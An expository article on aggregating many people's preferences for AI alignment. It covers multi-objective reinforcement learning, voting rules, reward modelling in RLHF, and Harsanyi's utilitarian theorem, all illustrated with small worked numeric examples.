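# Social choice, multi-objective reinforcement learning and the alignment of AI with many people

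## Vector rewards, voting rules and learning from human feedback

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine the votes, preferences or welfare of many individuals into one collective decision. It goes back to the work on elections by Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and it expanded in the twentieth century with the theorems of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a younger subject, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from several reward signals at once. Both subjects apply to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, when people intend different things.

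A small example with invented numbers illustrates much of the difficulty. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. The agent should serve the interests of three people, called stakeholders. Each stakeholder receives some reward over time, and all three measure it on the same scale.

| Policy | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
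|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Policy A has the largest total but leaves the third stakeholder with very little. Policy C gives every stakeholder the same reward, but the first two each get seven points less than under A. Policy B differs from C by one point in every column. More training will not settle which policy to deploy, because the developer already knows exactly what each one gives each stakeholder.

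### From one reward to a vector

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For an agent that operates a dam, the state might be the lake's level and the season, and the action might be how far to open the gates. The transition function would account for uncertain rainfall. After each action the agent receives a reward. Later rewards count for less because a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The total reward is the discounted sum over a run, or episode, and an ordinary agent looks for the policy with the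 highest expected total.

A multi-objective Markov decision process changes one component. The reward is now a list of $d$ numbers, one per objective, and a policy $\pi$ therefore earns a list of expected totals, its value vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_{t+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Each row of the table is such a vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the dam as a standard example. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake kept low enough not to flood. Hydropower adds a further demand.

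Engineers usually combine the objectives into a single score instead of using a vector. They put a large penalty on floods and a bonus on power output, train the agent, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this search stops at the first tolerable policy, which may be far from the best one, and that engineers have to guess at trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide. A single score also makes the agent's decisions hard to question. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. With separate scores, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point, and could then dispute either that estimate or how the robot weighed the two risks.

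### Pareto optimality and the scalarisation function

Any two policies can be compared when each is valued by a single number, but often not when each is valued by a vector. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. A fourth policy worth (11, 11, 9) could be ruled out because B dominates it. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal because, between any two of them, the first two stakeholders prefer one and the third prefers the other.

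Allowing lotteries does not remove any of them either. An agent that ran A one time in seven and C otherwise would give the stakeholders 12, 12 and about 9.7 on average, which is slightly worse than B for the third and no better for the others.

The value vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) defines a Pareto coverage set as a set of policies that reaches every point of the front. Choosing a policy from the front requires a scalarisation function, which turns each vector into a single number (much of the technical literature calls it a "utility function"). Adding up the entries gives 38, 34 and 33 for A, B and C, so A wins. Taking the smallest entry gives 2, 10 and 11, so C wins. When the entries are the utilities of different people, the scalarisation function is a welfare function,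 and some respectable welfare functions rank B first.

Applying the function to each reward as it arrives, and then using ordinary reinforcement learning, works for a weighted sum but generally fails for other functions. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two steps and two objectives. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, whatever the agent does, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The episode's score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that keeps track of the first reward can always choose the opposite one and finish on (4, 4), for a score of 4. An agent that looks only at its current state picks wrongly half the time and averages 2. An agent that took the minimum at every step would have nothing to learn from,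 because every reward contains a zero. The agent therefore has to apply such a function to totals, and it may need to keep a running total for each objective. Vamplew and Foale conclude that an agent that does this still needs its reward signal, or a learned substitute for it, after training has finished.

If the developer knows the function in advance and it will not change, the agent can learn one policy that is best for that function. Otherwise, the agent can learn a set of policies, and someone can choose among them later. Hayes and colleagues recommend the second approach for the dam, because nobody can write down the preferences of everyone around the lake beforehand, but a local council can look at a range of learned policies and pick one. If the council changes its mind in a few years, it can switch to another policy in the set without retraining the agent.

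The Pareto-optimal set contains a best policy for every scalarisation function that increases in each objective, but, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it can grow too large to learn. Learning the set also doesn't determine which policy to choose. In the table, for example, every option is in the set.

### Voting rules

A council that cannot agree on a welfare function might vote instead. A voting rule takes one ballot from each voter and returns a group decision, usually a winner. It does not require the voters' rewards to be measured on a common scale.

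Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all $n$ options. A voter's first choice gets $n-1$ points, the second $n-2$, and so on down to 0 for the last. Equivalently, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

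The three can point to three different options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates, relabelled W to Z in this table:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

W wins under plurality with 8 first places, although 13 voters put W last. X wins the Borda count with 44 points, ahead of Y on 38, W on 24 and Z on 20. Y is the Condorcet winner because it beats W by 13 to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7. Borda's case for X is that it loses only to Y, by one vote, while all 21 voters prefer it to Z. Condorcet's case for Y is that a majority prefers it to each of the other alternatives. Theorists still disagree about whether Borda or Condorcet was right.

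There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third y to z to x, and the rest z to x to y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, which is called a majority cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits Condorcet with observing that majority preferences can be inconsistent in this way even when each person's preferences are consistent. The Borda count doesn't pick a winner here either, because all three options tie.

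The three policies cause no such trouble. Stakeholders 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and stakeholder 3 ranks them C, B, A. Two of the three stakeholders rank A first, so it beats both B and C by two votes to one. The Borda scores are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Every rule described so far picks A.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all of these rules use the same ballots, which omit most of the information in the table. A ranking is ordinal, meaning that it records which option a person prefers but not by how much. The rewards in the table are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps count too. Raising stakeholder 3's reward under A from 2 to 9.9 would not change any ballot. For stakeholder 1, moving from B to A adds six points of reward and moving from C to B adds only one, but each step adds one Borda point. A defender of voting can answer that this is a strength,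 since nobody can reliably measure one person's gains against another's, and the table's common scale was an assumption. If the scale is real, though, the vote has ignored a loss of nine points to one person.

### Learning from people's comparisons

Sensors and meters supply the rewards for a dam, but no instrument measures how good an answer to a question is. Developers of language models rely instead on people's judgments, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The pipeline has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early version, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

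1. Annotators, the people who label the training data, write good answers to a sample of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this.
2. Annotators compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, over some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
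3. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

In decision-process terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. An episode ends after one answer, so there are no later rewards to discount.

The second step needs a way to get from choices to scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their scores:

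$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score would change nothing, so the numbers have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, so that the annotators' own written answers scored 0 on average. The third step then maximises

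$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that came out of the first step, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalise the movement. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

This pipeline turns many people's comparisons into a single score per answer, not a vector, so scalarisation happens somewhere in the second step without anyone choosing a function for it. How much that matters depends on why annotators differ. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. If they share a standard and sometimes slip, the other 27 per cent is noise and averaging it away is sensible. If they hold different standards, fitting the reward model is itself preference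 aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026); under idealised conditions, its scores rank answers as a Borda count would. Suppose the three stakeholders served as annotators and A, B and C were answers. Every pair would split two to one. The pooled data would look the same if three people with one shared standard had each made an occasional mistake. Once the developers drop the annotators' names, nobody can tell from the data that the same person was outvoted each time.

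Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had captured the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves. The annotators were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, and the data was more than 96 per cent English. There is some evidence that the result carried over to other people. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the annotators in the training data. But all the annotators followed the same detailed instructions, so the small gap is little evidence of how well the models would predict people's choices on prompts that divide the wider public.

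RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF still handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, where no program can determine whose judgment is right.

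### Several values, steerability and a jury

*Position*, a roadmap by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) for what they call pluralistic alignment, presents three possible meanings of "serving people who disagree" as benchmarks. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) express each meaning in terms of reward vectors.

A reward vector has a separate entry for each value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A multi-objective benchmark scores a system on several such values and reports every score. Anyone who wants a single ranking must state the function that combines the scores.

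A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one system can move between compromises while in use, for instance when a new user has different priorities. This corresponds to learning a set of policies and choosing among them at run time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a benchmark assumes that values can be traded off against each other, which many philosophers deny.

In a jury-pluralistic benchmark, each member of a chosen population has a function that assigns a number to every answer, and a welfare function combines the numbers. The reward vector has one entry per person, as in the table of three policies. Vamplew and colleagues consider two ways to reach a decision from this vector. The developer can fix the welfare function in advance, which they expect to be very difficult and liable to represent average preferences at the expense of minorities. Or the agent can learn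 the Pareto-optimal policies and let the stakeholders choose among them by consultation or vote, which is slow and has the known defects of voting rules. They also note that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of objectives, and that most published work considers between two and four. A jury of only the InstructGPT annotators would need about forty objectives.

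## What the entries of the reward vector stand for

Results about elections can apply to reward vectors because the two problems have the same form. Each objective corresponds to a voter, each policy to a candidate, and the scalarisation function to the rule that turns ballots into a result. A policy's score on an objective represents that voter's opinion of the candidate, as a number or, if only the order matters, as a rank.

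The mathematics of social choice does not require voters to be human, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Philosophers of science have treated theoretical virtues as voters that rank rival theories, and decision analysts have done the same with the factors in a decision. For AI, Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as voters over a model's possible answers. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking constructed by methods* (2016) uses eight "virtual voters", one for each factor of industrial performance, which avoids adding up quantities that have no common unit. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, whose metrics often rank models differently. It looks for a way around Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule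 for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

If the entries of the reward vector stand for values, such as safety and helpfulness, the aggregation rule determines trade-offs within one judgment of what is good. If they stand for people, it determines whose interests take priority. Both kinds of trade-off arise when the entries stand for values that each person weighs differently.

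### Values within people

Vamplew and colleagues handle the mixed case with two levels of functions. The reward vector has one entry per value, so each policy $\pi$ earns a value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. Each stakeholder $i$ has a personal utility function $u_i$ that turns this vector into one number, and a welfare function $W$ combines the numbers:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = W\big(u_1(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}), \ldots, u_n(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\big)$$

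The comparison with voting now applies twice. Within each $u_i$ the values are the voters, and within $W$ the people are.

A developer might hope to skip a level by asking each person how much each value matters, averaging the answers, and training a policy on the averaged weights. This is safe if every $u_i$ is a weighted sum and $W$ is a plain average, because the average of several weighted sums of the same vector equals one weighted sum with averaged weights. With other utility functions it can pick a different policy. Suppose two policies earn scores for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, and two stakeholders have the utilities

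$$u_1 = h^{3/4}s^{1/4}, \qquad u_2 = h^{1/4}s^{3/4}$$

Stakeholder 1 cares more about helpfulness and stakeholder 2 about safety, but a policy that scores near zero on either value is worth little to both. Averaging their exponents gives $h^{1/2}s^{1/2}$. With invented scores, the results are:

| Policy | $h$ | $s$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Average of the utilities | Utility with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
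| D | 16 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Averaging the utilities selects D, and averaging the weights selects E. If both people had used weighted sums with the same weights, D would have scored 8.5 and E 4.5 with either method.

Averaging the weights selects E because it is best for an imaginary person who cares equally about both values, not because it may look fairer. Neither stakeholder is that person. Averaging the utilities selects D because stakeholder 1 gains 3.5 from it and stakeholder 2 loses only 2.5, which assumes that their utilities share a scale. A developer who wants to protect the worse-off stakeholder can let $W$ take the smaller utility, which is 4.5 for E and 2 for D, and so select E, but only if the developer has kept the two people's utilities separate.

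The scheme also suits existing algorithms, which handle only a few objectives efficiently, because forty people who care about the same three values need three entries instead of forty. These algorithms would still struggle with a fuller list of values. Vamplew and colleagues note that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten entries. Some work on language models has used more, including a system that trades off 19 objectives.

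In 2024 they knew of no agent that used the whole scheme, but they thought a dataset called PRISM could help someone build one. Its participants rated language models' answers on attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity, and stated how important each attribute was to them. A developer could learn the reward vector from the ratings and construct each $u_i$ from the stated importance. However, the dataset is entirely in English, and its participants were online workers.

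### Where values are unlike voters

Fairness between the entries of a reward vector matters when they stand for people rather than values. Social choice theorists usually require anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, leave anonymity out of their minimum conditions for combining values, because the moral force of anonymity depends on what the inputs represent. A developer who gives safety more weight than brevity does not wrong either value, but giving one stakeholder more weight than another needs a justification. Conitzer and colleagues raise one possible justification, which is that some evaluators are more experienced.

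When the entries are people's ratings, someone who mildly dislikes an answer may rate it zero to drag down the average. Theorems about strategic voting address this problem, but they have little relevance when the entries are scores for values such as safety, unless the people who supply the scores have a stake in the outcome.

A more serious difference is that an election has a register of voters, while the designer of a reward vector chooses how many entries it has. In the earlier example, policies A, B and C gave three stakeholders (18, 18, 2), (12, 12, 10) and (11, 11, 11), and A had the largest sum. Suppose the third column stands for farmers, and the designer replaces it with two identical columns, one for arable farmers and one for dairy farmers. The sums become 40 for A and 44 for both B and C, so A drops from first to last. Under majority voting, A now ties with each rival instead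 of winning by two to one. A rule that uses only the smallest entry is unaffected.

Whether the split is a distortion depends on how many people each column represents. If there are twice as many farmers as people in either of the other groups, it corrects an error. A head count can settle that for people, but nobody can take a census of values. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a content-moderation agent that must decide whether to remove a post containing the photograph known as "Napalm Girl". They score the two options on three considerations:

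| Consideration | Remove the post | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | favourable | unfavourable |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | favourable |
| It is a historical document | unfavourable | favourable |

Leaving the post up wins by two to one if we count favourable marks. If any consideration can veto an option, neither option is permissible. But the last two considerations could reasonably be grouped as public access, which would tie the count at one each even though the photograph is the same.

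Social choice theorists have studied a related abuse in online voting, where one person can vote under several names. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing so. Because this property only concerns manipulation by voters, it does not protect against a designer who lists the same concern twice, perhaps without noticing.

### Who gets an entry

When the entries stand for people, someone has to decide which people to include. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, and add that small children and animals may need others to represent them. If developers cannot ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. In practice, developers have recruited evaluators through platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk,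 Upwork and Scale AI.

Deciding who gets an entry can matter more than choosing the rule, because no welfare function can protect someone who has no entry. Without stakeholder 3, policy A is the best option for everyone who has an entry, so it wins even when policies are ranked only by how the worst-off of them fares.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues on similar grounds that society has no single ethical view for an AI system to follow. The aggregate depends on decisions about whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). His later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers people who try to bias the result by manipulating the society itself, at the extreme by changing who belongs to it through fertility policy or genocide.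 Baum and Slavkovik conclude that developers who hand moral questions to the public have only moved their own moral choices into the design of the procedure, where others may find them harder to see.

Even with standing settled, developers can put only some questions to some people. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a problem in statistics. The developer observes a sample of pairs, each consisting of a randomly drawn person's judgment on a randomly drawn issue, and must choose collective answers to all the issues. For yes-or-no issues, a set of answers has a utility equal to the average share of the population that agrees with it. Qiu proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, agreement in the sample is within $\epsilon$ of agreement in the population for every permitted set of answers at once, provided that the number of sampled pairs is at least

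$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}\left(\log \mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which every combination of yes and no answers is permitted. It measures how flexible the permitted answers are. Halving the tolerated error requires slightly more than four times as many judgments. A more flexible model also needs more judgments, because with too few it can fit the quirks of the sample. With enough judgments, choosing the answers that agree with the most sampled judgments comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best achievable agreement.

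The theorem specifies what a large dataset can do, but its assumptions are demanding. It covers only the population the developer sampled, so its guarantee for a million judgments from online contractors doesn't extend to other people. It also assumes independent draws, whereas the 40 or so InstructGPT annotators each judged many answers. Because utility here means average agreement, even the best result can leave the same minority outvoted on every issue.

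### Whether preferences are the right input

A different objection is that developers should not aggregate preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the preferences people express may differ both from what would benefit them and from what they judge best overall. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up those answers may fairly measure immediate enjoyment, but it is a poor way to decide whether developers should offer such a model, because the question left out legal and moral considerations.

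Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that the usual description of RLHF is wrong. Annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. They are applying a standard, and their judgments may have little to do with what they want for themselves. On this view, preferences are also a poor foundation for alignment because they rest on values and reasons, change over time, and can adapt to oppressive or addictive circumstances. Some options may not be comparable at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and have the stakeholders negotiate those norms.

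Defenders of aggregation can accept much of this. One remedy that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list is to represent several values without forcing them into one number, so the objection applies most strongly to vectors in which each entry is one person's overall utility. Social choice theory also does not require preferences as its input. Conitzer and colleagues point to existing work on combining grades, approvals and judgments about whether propositions are true. If stakeholders disagree about what a good assistant should do, some procedure still has to turn their views into one standard, and as with any such procedure, someone must decide whose views count and how much.

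Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two answers to that. They distinguish an agreement that each person has reason to accept from a total in which one person's gain cancels another's loss. They also argue that if there are many AI systems with different roles, nobody needs one standard for all of humanity. Conitzer and colleagues see the appeal of using many systems, which they compare to a dinner party splitting up between two restaurants, but they note that a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

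Replacing preferences with norms does not remove the need for an aggregation rule, as the defenders argue, but it does change what the entries of the reward vector stand for. The same rule can pick different winners depending on whether people are asked "Would you enjoy this?" or "Should an assistant do this?", and no theorem about voting determines which question to ask.

### Learning the entries from comparisons

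If nobody can write down the reward vector, an algorithm might learn it from people's choices, as RLHF learns a single reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such choices can reveal. An expert compares two runs of an agent and can call either one better, the two equal, or the two incomparable because each is better on a different objective. Earlier methods often discarded the incomparable cases, but here they serve as evidence of a conflict between objectives.

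Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to all four answers. Their model takes the difference between the two runs on each objective. The probability of each answer depends only on the sum of these differences and their standard deviation, which is large when the objectives conflict. The sum of the objectives can therefore be recovered from enough data. With two objectives, the individual entries can be recovered too, except for which is which and the scale of the gap between them. With three or more, infinitely many reward vectors fit the same answers equally well.

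For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and the same standard deviation, so the model assigns them the same probabilities. In the first, the better run is at least as good on every objective, but in the second it is worse on the third objective. If the entries stood for people, we could not tell from the answers whether anyone had been harmed. We could still find a policy that is best for the equally weighted sum, but that is the one case in which the separate entries are not needed. This result is specific to this model of the expert, and richer answers might provide more information.

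One way around the problem is to ask about each value by name. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) have each member of a simulated society compare pairs of runs, once for each value and once for overall preference. Their algorithm learns one reward vector for the whole society from the answers about single values, and several sets of weights from the overall preferences. It assigns each member to the set of weights that best predicts that member's choices. The algorithm alternates between assigning members and adjusting the rewards and weights, while a policy that takes the weights as an input learns to act on them. New runs from that policy provide more pairs to compare.

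They tested the algorithm in two small environments, with ten runs in each. In the first, firefighters rescue people from a burning building and balance professionalism against saving lives at all costs. The society had 15 simulated members, three for each of five weightings. The learned clusters reproduced 96.8 per cent of the members' overall preferences on comparisons held back from the initial training data, compared with 92.2 per cent for an earlier multi-objective method. The algorithm found four clusters in eight runs and five in the other two. In the second environment, a car balances reaching its destination against pedestrians' safety and the comfort of the ride. This society had 28 members with 14 weightings, and the algorithm grouped them into four to six clusters. It reproduced 90.8 per cent of overall preferences, compared with 89.0 per cent for the earlier method. Its learned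 comfort reward was less accurate and did not match about a quarter of the members' comparisons.

The policies were mostly near the best available trade-offs without quite reaching them. In the firefighter environment, just under half of the learned weightings led to a policy on the reference Pareto front. The tests also favoured the method, because the simulated members all shared one underlying reward vector and used weighted sums. Real people may disagree about both what counts as safe and how much safety matters, in which case a single shared vector would misdescribe some of them.

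Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the first level of the two-level scheme and leave out the second. They estimate a linear $u_i$ for each cluster and give each cluster its own policy, so they don't need a welfare function to choose between clusters. This suits a product that can behave differently for different users, but a fire service that could adopt only one of the four policies would still have to decide how much weight to give each cluster.

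## Weighted sums and Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest scalarisation function multiplies each entry of the value vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = w_1V_1^{\pi} + w_2V_2^{\pi} + \cdots + w_dV_d^{\pi}$$

Combining objectives in a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) describes it as the most common method in multi-objective learning. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a mine. The objectives are the kilos of each mineral the mine produces, the weights are the market prices, and the weighted sum is the market value of the output.

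### From a vector back to one reward

Weighted sums are popular largely because they are easy to optimise. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the weights can move inside the expectation:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{r}_{t+1}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t+1})\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected total of an ordinary reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning works for a weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues note that a weighted sum always has a best policy that needs neither randomness nor memory. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, an agent that scored episodes by the smaller total had to remember its first reward. With equal weights it wouldn't need to, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are worth the same. Scoring each episode and then averaging the scores also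 gives the same result as averaging the totals and then scoring the averages.

In the table of three policies, equal weights select A, which has the largest total. Stakeholders 1 and 2 receive the same amount as each other under every policy, so if their weights are equal, the choice depends on the ratio of stakeholder 3's weight to each of theirs. A is selected if the ratio is below 1.5, B if it is between 1.5 and 2, and C if it is above 2. With weights of 0.275, 0.275 and 0.45, for example, A scores 10.8, B 11.1 and C 11.

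If the weights keep changing, as mineral prices do, a developer can learn a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for each choice of weights. All three policies in the table belong to this set.

### The theorem and its proof

Convenience is a poor reason to leave stakeholder 3 with 2 points. A better argument for weighted sums comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Following a policy is a prospect, and so is tossing a coin to choose between two policies. The theorem has three premises:

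1. Each stakeholder's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. This condition is known as Pareto indifference.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four axioms in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Completeness means that any two prospects can be ranked. Transitivity means that if X is no worse than Y and Y is no worse than Z, X is no worse than Z either. Independence means that if X is better than Y, it remains better when we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both. Continuity means that if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when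 it is low enough.

If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign a utility to every outcome so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The person's choices between gambles determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, so only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Suppose the rewards in the table are stakeholder 1's utilities. Moving from C to B adds 1 point and moving from C to A adds 7, so stakeholder 1 must be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a one-in-seven chance of A and C otherwise.

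The proof is short if every combination of the stakeholders' outcomes is possible. Take two stakeholders, each with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $W(a,b)$ be the group's utility when stakeholder 1 gets $a$ and stakeholder 2 gets $b$, and set the group's zero so that $W(0,0)=0$. We can write the group's utility in this way because the third premise makes the group indifferent between any two outcomes that give both people the same utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then compare two lotteries:

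- an even chance of $(a,b)$ or $(0,0)$
- an even chance of $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$

Stakeholder 1 expects $a/2$ from either lottery, and stakeholder 2 expects $b/2$. Both are indifferent, so the group is too. Because the group also ranks prospects by expected utility, the two lotteries must have the same expected group utility, which gives

$$W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$$

Next, compare $(a,0)$ for certain with a gamble that gives $(1,0)$ with probability $a$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise. Stakeholder 1 expects $a$ from both and stakeholder 2 gets 0 from both, so the group is again indifferent, and $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$. The same reasoning gives $W(0,b) = b\,W(0,1)$. If we write $w_1$ for $W(1,0)$ and $w_2$ for $W(0,1)$, then

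$$W(a,b) = w_1a + w_2b$$

The result extends to any number of stakeholders. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) states it for policies in a Markov decision process and notes that the same weights must apply in every state and to every policy. An agent that gives more weight to whoever has fared worst so far therefore violates one of the theorem's premises. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pitis shows that fixed weights cause problems when stakeholders discount the future at different rates.

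The premises exclude other rules, such as ranking outcomes by the smaller of two utilities. A fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5). If the group scores each outcome and then averages the scores, the toss scores 0 and the certain (5, 5) scores 5, which violates the third premise. If the group averages each stakeholder's utility first, the toss scores 5, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 0. The group then prefers a toss between two equally good outcomes to either of them, which independence forbids.

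### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. With only Pareto indifference as a premise, some could be zero or negative. Pitis accepts this to allow for deviant preferences. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, for example, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. To guarantee positive weights, we need the stronger premise that the group prefers one prospect to another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

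The weights may not be unique either. No policy in the table treats stakeholders 1 and 2 differently, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for them lead to the same choices as 0.3 and 0.3. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem still holds when some combinations of outcomes are impossible, but the proof is harder and several sets of weights may fit.

Equal weights are meaningful only if the stakeholders' utilities share a unit. Doubling one person's rewards has the same effect as doubling that person's weight, which Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider a major shortcoming of adding up rewards. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that equal weights follow if two conditions are added to Harsanyi's premises. Well-being must be comparable between people, and two outcomes must be equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The group's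 value is then a plain sum of utilities on one common scale.

### Is the sum utilitarian?

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism. Its utilities represent how a person ranks gambles, and the premises do not make them a measure of that person's well-being. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas utilitarian conclusions need cardinal utility.

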